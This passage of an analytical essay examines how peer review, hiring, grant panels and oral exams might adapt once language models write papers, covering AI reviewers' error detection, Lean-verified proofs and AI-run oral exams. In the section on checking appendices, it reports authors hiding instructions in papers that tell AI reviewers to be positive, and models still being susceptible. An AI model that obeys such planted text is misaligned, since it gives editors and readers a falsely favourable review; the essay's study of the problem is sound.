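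The editors mention the pressure to publish and the state of commercial publishing, but Belshaw notes that almost every remedy they propose falls on individual authors. He argues that declarations, bans and lists of offenders work just well enough to relieve the pressure for deeper change. In an Oxford University Press study cited in the editorial, almost half of authors thought that disclosing AI use counted against them, so stricter rules could reduce disclosure and then prompt calls for even stricter rules. The editors describe the publisher as "very content with the increase in copy", so it has little reason to object to the volume. Belshaw worries that the people the editors want to protect, early-career researchers and those from outside the English-speaking world, are the most likely to end up on a list of offenders.

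He offers no data to show that policing delays reform. He accepts that editors have to use the powers they have, which let them reject manuscripts now but not change universities' promotion policies.

Incentives probably affect how many papers researchers submit. Most promotion policies for full professors still count publications, and after ChatGPT's release, business schools under stronger pressure from a ranking increased their submissions to *Organization Science* more than others did. But universities were counting papers long before 2022, so counting alone can't explain a sudden jump in submissions. More plausibly, AI saved researchers time, and the credit system encouraged them to use it to write more papers. If so, either limiting submissions or changing the rewards could reduce the number of submissions.

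Limits on submissions would take effect much faster than a change in how much papers count. arXiv announced its cap on the day it took effect. A lecturer who hopes for promotion in 2030 is already writing the papers for it. Even if her own university stops counting papers, she has a reason to publish as many as she can, because she might move to one that still counts them. Editors therefore need some way to limit submissions in the meantime, even if Belshaw is right about the cause.

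### Judging a few chosen works

Instead of counting papers, a university can ask each candidate for, say, her three best works and ignore the rest. Suppose the quality of each paper is a random number between 0 and 1. The best three of six papers average 0.71, and the best three of 24 average 0.92. Writing 24 papers instead of six would quadruple a candidate's credit under a simple count but raise it by only 29% under this rule. If haste also lowers the quality of every paper by a quarter, her best three average 0.69, slightly less than if she had written six carefully.

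Judging applicants by a few chosen papers weakens the incentive to mass-produce papers but doesn't remove it, and it only works if committees read the papers. In the faculty search that gave each reader 195 files, reading three papers per applicant at an hour each would have taken every reader 585 hours. Reading three papers each from a shortlist of ten would take 30 hours. Committees have time to do this for a shortlist, but they need another way to draw it up. If they use publication counts or famous journals, applicants will keep writing to meet those criteria.

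Committees without time to read the works closely may also rely on the journal's name. That would pass the judgement back to the reviewers whose workload the reform was meant to reduce.

### Narrative CVs

Some funders, including UKRI, ask applicants for a narrative CV, in which they describe their main contributions in prose instead of listing every publication. Applicants can then get credit for work that a publication count misses, such as training students, maintaining software or building a dataset that other laboratories use. Someone with few papers can also explain why one of them mattered.

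The format now has a weakness, because a language model can turn an ordinary career into an impressive story in seconds. A panel therefore has to judge facts it can check, such as "eleven laboratories use my dataset", rather than claims anyone could make, such as "I have shaped the direction of my field".

Panels can make narrative CVs more informative by asking for a few specific claims, each with a link to the work or the name of someone who can confirm it. They needn't check every claim. If an applicant makes four claims and has invented one, checking one at random gives a 25% chance of finding the false claim, and checking two gives a 50% chance. This takes far less time than reading all of the applicant's papers, and a call to the person named will expose a false claim, however well a model has written it, unless that person is willing to lie too.

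## Ignoring the prose: reviewing the idea and checking the record by machine

A panel that checks the facts in a narrative CV already pays little attention to its prose. In October 2026 Kostakos proposed that journals and conferences treat papers the same way. He expects AI to eventually write and review most papers, and he wants people to keep deciding which research is worth doing.

### A short brief and a long appendix

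The proposal splits each paper into two parts:

1. The author writes a 1,500-word brief that presents the idea and argues for its value.
2. Everything else goes into an appendix of any length, including methods, results, data, related work and references.
3. Language models check the appendix. They rerun the code, recompute the statistics, query the data again and produce a checklist.
4. Human reviewers read the brief alongside the checklist. They decide whether the pursuit is worthwhile, whether the approach is convincing and whether the likely gains justify the effort.
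5. The journal or conference accepts the paper only if both parts pass.

*Nature* and *Science* already pair a short main text with a long supplement. Machine-learning conferences have had short page limits and unlimited appendices for years, and their reviewing crisis is arguably worse than anyone else's. Kostakos thinks this is because they shortened the text without changing what reviewers do with it.

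The brief would save time. In the earlier example, an author who used AI to submit 50 papers a year instead of five took up 750 hours of reviewing instead of 75. If reviewers spend half an hour on each brief instead of five hours on each paper, her 50 submissions take 75 hours again. But another tenfold rise in submissions would bring the total back to 750 hours, so a journal might still need a cap.

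A language model can also write the brief's case for an idea in seconds, and may have supplied the idea as well, so a good brief doesn't show that its author worked hard or knows the subject. Kostakos accepts this. A language model drafted parts of his own paper, and he tells readers they shouldn't care. That may suit an editor, but a promotion committee would learn little about a candidate from her accepted briefs. Any visible effort would be in the appendix, for example in data that took months to collect.

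Kostakos wants reviewers' judgements to act as a "reward function", the score that an automated system is designed to increase. One risk is that authors can use models to learn what reviewers like. Tao (2026) warns in *Mathematics in the age of AI* that generative AI is unusually good at finding the gap between a measure and what it is supposed to measure.

### Kostakos's answers to objections

Critics might say that reviewers would reward a good pitch while nobody read the methods. Kostakos replies that a seductive brief would still fail if its claims had no sound appendix behind them. This answer works well for claims with no evidence, but less well for badly designed studies. Suppose a researcher asks employees how much a new policy has helped them and never asks whether it has hurt. Her code runs and her averages are correct, so the appendix could pass. The flaw is in the questionnaire,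 which reviewers don't have to open, and they judge her approach from her own summary.

Reviewers might also paste the brief into a model and submit its answer. Kostakos says they probably already do this with twenty-page papers, and that a shorter text and a more interesting task would give them a reason to write their own answers. Some would, but the proposal includes no way to stop or detect those who don't.

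Models have been poor at this kind of judgement. Verma (2026), in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*, asked six OpenAI models to review 137 papers from a conference that accepted fewer than a quarter of its submissions. Four accepted nearly all the papers, and the other two, o3 and GPT-5, accepted about two thirds. Newer models may be stricter, but *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) reports that a single AI rewrite raises the scores that AI reviewers give a paper. Reviewers who delegated their judgement to AI would therefore be rewarding prose again without knowing it.

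A third objection is that "worthwhile" is more subjective than the usual criteria. Kostakos agrees, but says that reviewers already present their tastes as judgements of soundness, and that an explicit judgement is easier to challenge. He also accepts that a model could choose a field's goals as rationally as people can. He thinks people should choose anyway, because goals depend on values and people have to live with the results.

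This reply succeeds in principle, but it doesn't make the judgements consistent. Kostakos notes that funders have asked similar questions for decades, and in the UKRI data two reviewers' scores for the same proposal had a correlation of only 0.24. Averaging more reviewers would help. If quality accounts for 24% of the variation in one reviewer's scores, then for the average of *n* reviewers it accounts for

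0.24*n* / (1 + 0.24(*n* − 1)).

That is 49% for three reviewers and 76% for ten. Ten people could each spend half an hour on a brief in the time one reviewer now spends on a paper. A journal that now uses three reviewers per paper would get much more consistent decisions in a third of the reviewing time. It could handle three times as many submissions, or ten times as many if only three people read each brief.

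### How many errors AI reviewers find

Researchers usually test AI reviewers by planting errors in papers and counting how many they find. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. GPT-5.5, the best system tested, caught 71 for about 30 cents per paper, and the worst caught 30. Human reviewers in the older experiments found between a quarter and a third of planted errors, though those experiments used different errors.

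A checker that catches 71% of errors is better at exposing careless papers than at certifying sound ones. If a paper has three errors and the checker's chance of catching each is independent, it will find at least one 98% of the time but all three only 36% of the time.

Authors can also run the checker before they submit. Litvak ran the general-purpose models three times on the same papers, and the repeat runs found no additional errors. An author who corrects everything the journal's model finds could therefore pass with the errors it missed still in the paper. Her paper will be better, but the journal will learn little from the pass. Using several models would help, since the general-purpose models together caught 91 errors and all the systems together caught 93.

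The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. In one paper, Litvak had deleted the statements about registering the study in advance and reporting every measure, and no system flagged their absence. A journal could reduce this problem by requiring authors to fill in a form, because a program can easily detect an empty box.

#### Running code instead of reading

Kostakos wants models to rerun the analysis as well as read it, and there is some evidence that rerunning it matters. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 recent preprints in astrophysics and machine learning. They gave Claude Opus 4.7 detailed reviewing instructions and tested it with and without tools such as code execution.

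| Errors caught in the astrophysics papers | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical | 79% | 91% |
| Mathematical | 55% | 71% |
| Citations | 21% | 27% |

Citation errors in this test included misquoting a result and reversing a cited paper's conclusion. Zubeldia and colleagues' own system, which always retrieves the cited papers, caught 47% of these errors in astrophysics, more than any other system.

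#### False alarms

Most systems had false-positive rates below 10% on the unaltered papers, but even that could be a problem for a checker that makes many comments. GPT-5.5 made about 51 per paper in Litvak's test, which did not measure how many were wrong. If one in ten were wrong, each paper would get about five false alarms, and almost no sound paper would get a clean report. Somebody would have to read the appendix to decide which complaints were justified, which is the work Kostakos hoped to hand to machines.

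Stricter AI reviewers miss more valid points. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) reports that 94% of GPT-5.4's comments met the study's standard for being correct, significant and well supported, but the model found only 27% of the known valid points. Claude Opus 4.5 found 38%, but only 75% of its comments met the standard.

AI reviewers seem most useful alongside people who have read the whole paper. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) found that human and AI reviewers mostly commented on different paragraphs. A large AI conference added one AI review to at least two human reviews for each of 22,977 papers. According to Verma, about half of the committee members and chairs who answered a survey said the AI had found problems that people would have missed, and about one in seven said it had changed their evaluation. Under Kostakos's proposal, reviewers would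 read only the brief, so problems that people notice and machines miss could get through.

### Data that nobody can rerun

Rerunning published analyses by hand is slow. *PaperRepro* (2026) cites a project in which 347 researchers reproduced 110 social science papers. Coding agents can now do some of this work. In *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (2026), agents recovered a large share of published social science results from the text and data, without the original code. Vague method descriptions were an important obstacle, so Kostakos's unlimited appendix could help by giving authors room to be exact.

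The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) is more cautious. It reports that agents are good at confirming that files and scripts exist but struggle to judge whether a reproduced social science result is correct. It also argues that checking gets harder as research moves from code to measurements of people.

Even a perfect rerun only shows that the results follow from the data. If a researcher invents 500 survey responses, the code will reproduce her averages exactly. A model could also generate the responses for her, so the appendix, like the prose, can take little effort to produce.

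| Kind of research | What a machine can check | What remains unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Whether the code gives the reported results | Whether the author left out failed runs |
| Survey | Whether the statistics match the data | Whether real people gave the answers |
| Fieldwork | Whether quotations match the notes | Whether the notes describe what happened |
| Archival history | Whether quotations match the scanned documents | Whether other documents contradict them |

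Fieldworkers often can't deposit full interview transcripts because they have promised confidentiality. A journal that required machine-checkable data would exclude some of their work unless it made exceptions, and then it would be relying on trust again. It could instead send someone to inspect the original notes or ask an archivist to confirm a document, but this takes much longer than running a script.

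For essays, Kostakos suggests putting the whole text in the appendix and using the brief to explain its argument and why it matters. A machine could check the quotations but would have no experiment to rerun, so the decision would depend almost entirely on the brief, which is easier to fake.

Authors can also try to manipulate the checker. Some scientists have hidden instructions in their papers that tell AI reviewers to be positive, and *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) found that current models were still susceptible to them. These instructions won't affect a program that recomputes an average, but a model that reads an appendix of unlimited length and writes the checklist might follow them. Kostakos leaves open who would audit the checkers.

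### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics is the clearest case where a machine can establish that a result is right. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. Mathematicians can write such proofs in Lean, a programming language whose software checks every step.

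On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture by Leslie Valiant that had been a central problem since the late 1970s. It concerns two calculations on a square grid of numbers. For a grid with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, they are

determinant = *ad* − *bc*

permanent = *ad* + *bc*.

The permanent and the determinant of a grid look almost the same, but the permanent of a large grid takes far more additions and multiplications to compute, and the number needed grows faster than any fixed power of the grid's size. Both proofs come with Lean code. Aaronson (2026) says in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that this certifies them well beyond what a mathematics journal would normally demand.

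Readers of a Lean proof don't need to trust its author, or even know whether the author was human, because anyone can run the code. This could help an amateur who has nobody to endorse her on arXiv.

The check doesn't depend on the quality of the prose either. In October OpenAI released an AI-written proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find approximate solutions to many optimisation problems. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had spent years on the conjecture, found the paper "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help". The paper came with a Lean certificate, so a referee who rejected it for its prose would have rejected a correct proof of a major result.

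#### Checking the right statement

Lean checks that the code proves the theorem stated in the code, but somebody still has to confirm that this is the theorem in the paper. OpenAI's October release contained 722 papers, fewer than half of them with Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). According to a passage from the same post quoted by theHigherGeometer, the code for about 38 of 290 results with Lean code didn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper announced a proof of a conjecture from 1960, but the main theorem in its code was a corollary. OpenAI had never said that the code covered every main theorem, but a reader who saw only that Lean code was attached could easily have assumed it did.

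The checking software can have faults too. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a spike that year in bugs found in Lean's core checker and other proof checkers, as AI models became good at finding them. Lean's developers responded by encouraging more independent checkers, and Breitner built one with a formal proof of its reliability.

On 20 November the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture related to the prime numbers, in 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains how volunteers certified it within about a day. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled the code, two tools confirmed that it proved that statement, and several independent checkers accepted the proof. A person reading one line per second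 without a break would have needed more than six months to read it all.

Other fields can't copy this directly. Tao notes in *Math 2.0* (2026) that mathematicians broadly agree on what counts as a correct proof and can check one without experiments or data from the world.

### Credit when a machine supplies the proof

A valid Lean proof shows a hiring committee that the theorem is true, but the person who submitted it may not understand it. In August 2026, according to Gusev and Bernal Neira, an Anthropic employee with no mathematical training asked an unreleased Claude model to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis, which predicts where certain points, called zeros, lie. The model didn't prove the hypothesis, but it raised the share of zeros proven to lie where predicted from about 42% to more than 66%. The employee left every mathematical choice to the model.

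The employee also chose one of the best-known problems in mathematics, which takes no special judgement. Posing a new question that turns out to matter deserves more credit, and mathematicians already give such credit to Valiant for his conjecture and to Subhash Khot for Unique Games. But it can take decades to find out which questions matter. A committee appointing someone this year would have to judge the candidate's questions from a written statement, which a model could also have produced.

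Guo (2026), in *Evaluating mathematical merit*, suggests giving an author credit only for contributions that standard AI tools can't reproduce, such as choosing the problem, making a decisive observation, creating concepts or organising a theory. Anything the tools can reproduce would earn no credit, even if a person did it by hand. This fits the view that effort is not value, but it would be hard to apply fairly. A model trained on a published paper may be able to reproduce its best idea, so a committee would have to use a model that had never seen the paper. Using a much newer model would also penalise the author for progress in AI since she did the work.

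Credit for choosing the method can be even harder to settle. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that about ten thousand agents had produced a proof that a version of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed a programme for proving such breakdowns. Tristan Buckmaster and Alpöge had extended it with help from AI, and had posted results for related equations the day before OpenAI's announcement. According to Gusev and Bernal Neira, Buckmaster says OpenAI started its run after hearing of their progress, while OpenAI says its investigation ruled out any influence from his prompts to its coding agent. A Lean check can confirm the proof but can't show where the approach came from.

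Explaining a result may be the best remaining basis for credit. In November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a faster algorithm for a classic network problem. They said AI had generated the main ideas, and they had verified the work, then simplified and clarified it. Tao wants mathematicians to give more credit for work like this and less for being first. In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) similarly want the profession to value understanding, judgement and communication above priority and publication records.

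McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard on the Riemann hypothesis: "we don't even know why the theorem is true". De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, go further and argue that a proof has to be shareable and give people understanding. A mathematician who wants to use the ideas elsewhere needs an explanation of why the theorem is true, even though it is true whichever definition of proof one prefers.

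Models may soon write good written explanations, however. Tao finds that their explanations now often dwell on trivial steps and rush the interesting ones, but he expects them to improve. He would therefore publish a proof, even a formally verified one, only if its authors can convincingly show that they could give a clear, expert-level talk on it.

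## Oral assessment: can conversation show what text no longer does?

Tao's test is whether a proof's authors could give an expert-level talk on it. The same test could work for theses, job applications and grant proposals, if universities and funders had time to talk to people.

### Why a conversation is harder to fake

Wojtowicz and DeDeo explain the advantage of questioning with an idea from cryptography. In 1985, Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff studied how one party can convince another that it knows something. They pointed out that a written proof is much harder to produce than an interactive one, because its author "has to answer in advance all possible questions".

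A good paper used to show that its author knew the subject well enough to foresee what readers would ask. A language model can now foresee the usual questions and answer them in the text. A live examiner can choose each question after hearing the last answer, so the candidate can't prepare every reply in advance.

A test of this kind needs to be complete, meaning that a person who has the knowledge can always convince the examiner, and valid, meaning that a person who lacks it has only a very small probability of doing so. Cryptographers can prove that a procedure has both properties. An oral exam has them only roughly, because they depend on how well people bluff and explain what they know. Unlike a costly signal, an oral exam doesn't have to deter anyone from trying.

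#### Probing a method section

Suppose a doctoral thesis reports that a reading programme improved children's test scores. The method section says that the author excluded 31 children who missed the second test. Most readers would move on, but an examiner might ask four questions:

1. Which children missed the test? The candidate says that 25 of the 31 were in the programme, and that most had often been absent.
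2. How could that affect the result? If children who are often absent tend to read poorly, excluding them raises the programme group's average, so the programme looks better than it was.
3. How could you check? She could compare the excluded children's scores on the first test with everyone else's.
4. What did you find when you did?

A good statistician who had never seen the thesis could explain the bias and suggest the check. But she couldn't say who the missing children were or what the check had shown, unless the thesis reported it. So questions about what happened test whether the candidate did the work, as well as the understanding that questions about reasons test. The examiner could hardly have planned the second question before hearing the answer to the first.

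Questions about a thesis can quickly separate candidates who understand it from those who don't. Suppose, for illustration, that a candidate who understands her thesis answers each question well 95% of the time, and one who doesn't answers well 40% of the time.

| | Chance of at least 5 good answers out of 6 | Chance of at least 10 out of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Understands the thesis | 97% | 98% |
| Doesn't understand it | 4% | 0.3% |

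If only 20 of 100 candidates understood their theses, about 85% of those who passed the six-question exam would understand theirs. This assumes that the answers are independent. An examiner learns less from six questions about one table than from six about different parts of the thesis, because a bluffer may happen to have studied that table.

### Understanding, authorship and hours

Academics already question one another on several occasions, which test somewhat different things.

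| Occasion | What the candidate has to do | What it mainly tests |
|---|---|---|
| Thesis defence | Answer specialists' questions about years of work | Understanding and authorship |
| Job talk | Present research to a department and take questions | Understanding |
| Grant interview | Defend a plan for work that hasn't started | Understanding |
| Oral check on submitted work | Explain the decisions in an assignment or paper | Authorship |

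A job talk is weaker evidence of authorship because much of the work may have been joint. A candidate who attended every meeting of her research group could explain an experiment that a colleague designed and ran. A grant interview takes place before the study, so the panel can ask what the applicant would do if recruitment failed or the main measurement was too noisy, but not what happened. It also can't tell whether the idea was originally hers.

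Universities are adopting oral checks because good coursework no longer shows that a student understands it. Ipeirotis and Rizakos (2026), in *Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI*, describe business students at New York University who submitted thoughtful, well-written project analyses. Many of them couldn't explain a single decision in their own work when their teachers asked in class. Clay Shirky, a vice provost at the university, told Fortune (2026) that instructors want to look students in the eye and ask whether they know the material.

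None of these occasions measures how many hours a student worked. A student who mastered a method in a week can answer as well as one who needed a year, and someone who worked hard on a confused project may answer badly. A student could also have AI write a thesis, study it closely for a month and defend it well. She would have earned much of a degree that certifies knowledge, but if the degree certifies that she can do research herself, the examiners need to ask about false starts and discarded results, which she would have to invent.

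### How far examiners agree

Oral exams have a poor reputation for reliability, meaning that a candidate's result might vary with the examiner or the questions. Most of the evidence comes from medicine, where oral exams are common. Torab-Miandoab, Ghafourifard and colleagues (2026), in *Structured approaches to improving outcomes of oral exam*, reviewed 102 studies, two thirds of which raised differences between examiners as a problem. *Assessment methods in medical specialist assessments in the DACH region* describes some of the causes. Examiners may give too much weight to their first or last impression, or let one impressive quality influence how they judge everything else.

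Oral exams are much more reliable when they are structured, meaning that examiners use set questions or cases and a common marking scheme. Abuzied and Nabag (2023), in *Structured viva validity, reliability, and acceptability as an assessment tool*, cite a 1989 study in which reliability was 0.3–0.4 for unstructured exams and 0.7–0.8 when examiners used a structured rating procedure, on a scale where 1 is perfect. By the formula for averaging reviewers' scores, a university would have to average about eight exams with a reliability of 0.35 to reach a reliability of 0.8, but only two with a reliability of 0.75.

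Asking every candidate the same questions makes their marks easier to compare, but later candidates can find out what to expect. Challen and Zilles note in *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) that tightly scripted exams also lose much of the flexibility that made people want a conversation. A reasonable compromise is to fix the topics and the marking scheme and let examiners choose the follow-up questions.

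Reliable marks can still measure the wrong thing. Researchers often test oral exams by comparing the marks with those from written exams. Abuzied and Nabag report a correlation of 0.44 for structured exams in one study and 0.20 for traditional ones. But a high correlation isn't quite what we want if an oral exam is supposed to reveal something that writing doesn't. Comparing the marks with later work would be a better test, and those results are mixed. Some studies in the review by Torab-Miandoab and colleagues found a moderate link with later performance, while others found that the marks didn't predict who would pass professional board exams.

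### Whether interviews predict good work

Employers have studied this question much more than universities have. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) summarises decades of research on how well selection methods predict job performance. For three of these methods, the table shows the average correlation with job performance and the gap between the average scores of White and Black candidates, in standard deviations.

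| Method | Correlation with job performance | White–Black gap in scores |
|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.19 | 0.32 |

If an employer hires the top-scoring fifth of candidates and scores follow a bell curve, people hired through structured interviews perform on average 0.59 standard deviations better than the whole candidate pool, compared with 0.27 for unstructured interviews. A hiring committee that chats informally with each finalist may therefore gain less than half of what it could from structured interviews of the same length.

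Conversation isn't the only alternative to a polished document, since a test of job knowledge does almost as well as a structured interview. In a supervised written exam, candidates also have to answer unforeseen questions without AI. But Ipeirotis and Rizakos most wanted to ask open-ended questions about a student's own project, and they argue that closed-book exams can't accommodate these.

Individual workplaces can differ widely from these averages. Sackett and colleagues estimate that structured interviews have a correlation below 0.18 in about one setting in ten. Huffcutt and Murphy (2023), in *Structured interviews*, suggest several reasons. Employers choose from as many as 18 ways of adding structure and typically use about six, so two "structured" interviews may have little in common. Some forms also seem to work less well for complex jobs, which is a concern for anyone hiring researchers.

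Interviewers also tend to reward people who speak well. Huffcutt and Murphy imagine a technically excellent tax accountant who seems a little distant and loses the job to a livelier but less capable rival. A university hiring a lecturer can fairly give some credit for speaking well, because the job requires it, but a funder choosing someone to run a laboratory has less reason to.

#### Interviews for doctoral places

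Direct evidence from academic selection is less encouraging. Hall, O'Connell and Cook (2017), in *Predictors of Student Productivity in Biomedical Graduate School Applications*, followed students who entered a doctoral programme at the University of North Carolina between 2008 and 2010. Before admission, each student typically had five half-hour interviews with different members of staff. Among the 142 students with enough recorded scores, those who went on to publish several first-author papers had not scored better in their interviews than those who published none.

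Recommendation ratings predicted later publication somewhat better. Referees rated applicants from 1 (exceptional) to 5 (below average). Students who later published at least three first-author papers averaged 1.60, compared with 1.93 for those who published but were never first author. The difference between the most productive students and those with no papers was not statistically significant.

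Hall and colleagues could only study people the programme had admitted. It received about 1,300 applications a year, interviewed about 300 people and made offers to at least 220 of them. The interviews may have excluded some people who would have done badly. The number of papers also depends on the supervisor and the project. Still, five half-hour interviews for each of 300 applicants would take 750 hours of staff time a year, so it is a little worrying that the scores didn't distinguish between the students who enrolled.

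All these interviews took place before capable language models existed, when written statements may still have given committees useful information. Interviews that added little then could add more if written statements are no longer informative.

### Exams run by AI

An AI examiner could make oral exams cheap enough for large groups. Ipeirotis and Rizakos used one for the final exam in a course on AI products, with 36 students in autumn 2025 and 37 the following spring. Students took the exam at home and recorded themselves on video. A voice agent asked them about their own project and then about a case from the course. Exams averaged 22 minutes in the first group and 30 in the second.

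Three language models from different companies marked each transcript separately, read one another's marks and reasons, and then revised their own. All three gave the same mark on 29% of the criteria in the first group and 49% in the second before this exchange, and on 74% and 86% after it. Good reasons may have changed the marks, or the models may simply have moved towards one another, so their initial agreement is better evidence of reliability than their later agreement.

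Nobody has yet tested whether the marks are right. The instructor and a teaching assistant also marked the first group's exams, and the instructor was more generous than two of the models. After reading the evidence those models cited, he accepted most of their stricter marks. The models may have been right, or he may have deferred to them. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) warns that human review of an AI's judgement is not a "cost-free oracle", and recommends comparing it with the judgement of people who haven't seen the AI's answer.

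The trial also shows that an AI examiner can easily become predictable. The designers told the agent to pick one of eight cases at random, but it picked the same one in six of its first seven exams. When they removed that case, it chose another in 14 of the next 22. A student who had heard about earlier exams could have prepared for the likely case. For the second group, ordinary code made the random choice, and no case came up in more than 22% of exams.

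Challen and Zilles built a typed version and used it with 11 students in a course on AI. One AI agent has the marking scheme and decides what to ask about next, while another talks to the student and never sees the answers, so it can't give them away. Students get full credit for a point only if they make it after a general prompt such as "can you say more?". They get partial credit if the examiner has to ask a leading question, because the question supplies some of the knowledge.

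Before using the system with students, the two researchers tested it on 11 simulated ones, some of whom knew nothing and tried to trick the examiner. They had to invent a scientific procedure as the exam topic, because a language model playing an ignorant student can't exclude what it learned about a real topic in training. They revised the system until all 11 got the intended grade. When they later reviewed the transcripts from real students, they found the marking needed to do more to avoid crediting students with ideas the examiner had introduced.

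#### A trial with 70,000 job applicants

*Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) reports a much larger experiment with a recruitment company that hires customer service staff in the Philippines. The company randomly assigned about 70,000 applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between them. Human recruiters made all the hiring decisions.

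Recruiters offered jobs to 9.73% of the applicants assigned to the AI and 8.70% of those assigned to a person. They don't seem to have made the extra offers by lowering their standards, because among people who accepted an offer, those from the AI group were 6% more likely to be in the job a month later. The later version of the study, Jabarian and Henkel (2026), *Voice AI in Firms*, adds that hires from the AI group were no less productive. The rate of reported gender discrimination was 3.30% with the AI and 5.98% with a person.

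The AI interviews still had drawbacks. About 5% of applicants ended the interview because they didn't want to talk to an AI, and the agent had technical problems in 7% of cases. eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports that recruiters took about twice as long to review the AI's interviews as interviews led by people.

The AI seems to have collected useful information partly by covering the required topics more consistently. That is a good reason to use it in interviews for entry-level jobs, where the questions are standard. A thesis examiner has to notice when an answer is subtly wrong and think of the right next question, and this experiment didn't test whether the AI can do that.

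### What it costs to talk to everyone

The ERC's 7,710 applications for 2027 Starting Grants show why funders can't simply replace reading with talking. Interviewing every applicant for half an hour with five panellists would take

7,710 × 0.5 × 5 = 19,275 hours,

or about 12 years of full-time work at 1,600 hours a year. Interviewing two applicants for each of the 373 grants would take

746 × 0.5 × 5 = 1,865 hours.

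This is affordable, but the panels would still have to reject 90% of applicants based on documents, and interviews can only correct mistakes among the people who remain. Suppose a tenth of all applicants are outstanding. If the documents are uninformative, the 746 people on the shortlist will include only about 75 outstanding ones, so even with perfect interviews, only a fifth of the grants could go to outstanding people. If the documents are good enough to triple the proportion of outstanding people on the shortlist, there will be about 224.

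Teachers have a similar problem on a smaller scale. Challen and Zilles cite a course in which oral exams for 40 students took 20 hours of the final week. Their own typed exam cost about 25 cents per student. Ipeirotis and Rizakos estimate that a half-hour voice exam costs about $3.40 at the normal rate, including marking. At that price, an AI could question all 7,710 ERC applicants for about $26,000. People would have to check that the AI could judge proposals in every field, and would still have to review the doubtful cases.

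Interviewing everyone would also change who applies. In the recruitment experiment in *Better Together* (2025), 4,323 people applied for four technology jobs, but only 1,108 completed the AI interview. Some of the others were probably not very interested, so the interview may have restored a little of the information that tailored letters used to give about how interested applicants were. Others may have disliked talking to a machine or had no quiet place for the interview.

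### Anxiety, accent and disability

Completeness fails when people know the answer but can't show it. In the New York trial, 83% of survey respondents in the first group and 63% in the second found the AI exam more stressful than a written one. About two thirds of each group still agreed that it had tested their understanding. All nine respondents who had taken an oral exam before found this one more stressful than a written exam. Unfamiliarity may therefore not be the main cause, though nine is a very small sample.

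Part of the stress came from faults the designers could reduce. The agent often asked several questions at once, and after five seconds of silence it interrupted to ask whether the student was still there. For the second group, the designers cut the share of turns with multiple questions from 31% to 11% and lengthened the pause to 15 seconds, though students still complained about interruptions. Practice exams also help. Some students with anxiety-related accommodations said they found the AI less stressful than a typical exam.

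Speaking in a second language is harder to fix. One international student said the difficulty lay in "articulating my thoughts under pressure in English". Suppose such a student understands her work as well as anyone but can answer only 80% of questions well in the time allowed, instead of 95%. Her chance of getting at least five out of six right falls from 97% to 66%. A university that replaced essays with oral exams could therefore bring back much of the language penalty that AI had reduced in writing. Students who stutter or need longer to process a question could be disadvantaged in the same way.

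Examiners can allow more time, mark content rather than fluency, and show the questions on a screen. A supervised typed conversation would still allow follow-up questions without requiring students to speak, but would be harder for those who type slowly. Ipeirotis and Rizakos recommend offering a choice of format, and acknowledge that they haven't checked whether their marks are fair to different groups of students.

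### Rehearsed answers

Candidates can prepare for questions, and a language model makes an excellent practice examiner. Ipeirotis and Rizakos argue that this isn't a problem, because a memorised answer soon fails under follow-up questions, and a student who has rehearsed enough to handle any follow-up has learned the material.

This reply is convincing for an exam about a subject, where learning is the aim. It is less convincing for a job interview question such as "tell me about a time when you solved a difficult problem". A model can make up a good, detailed story, and rehearsing it makes the candidate a better storyteller without giving her the experience. Interviewers can reduce the risk by asking about work they can check, such as a published analysis or code that she has to open and explain.

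### Live AI help

In a remote interview, a candidate can have a second AI listen to the questions and supply answers through an earpiece or on a screen. Wojtowicz and DeDeo count technical interviews among the tests that AI weakens, because a candidate who produces an obscure fact may have got it from a model. Ipeirotis and Rizakos accept that neither a transcript nor a video would expose someone who repeats such answers naturally.

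Asking more questions doesn't solve this problem. Suppose live AI help lets a candidate who doesn't understand her thesis answer 90% of questions well instead of 40%. Her chance of getting at least five out of six right rises from 4% to 89%. With 12 questions and a pass mark of 10, her chance with help is still 89%. Questions about what happened during the research are harder for the AI to answer unless she has given it the files, but it can make up a plausible answer.

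Torab-Miandoab and colleagues report that remote oral exams produced scores similar to those from in-person exams. But many of those remote exams were held because of the pandemic, when candidates had no capable language model to consult. In-person interviews, which UKRI plans for higher-risk awards, make hidden help much harder, but they exclude people who can't get a visa, afford the journey or leave someone they care for. A funder could instead ask a university near the candidate to provide a room and someone to supervise while the panel asks its questions by video. The candidate would still need to travel, but perhaps not nearly as far.

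## Records of the work: disclosure, contribution statements and traces of process

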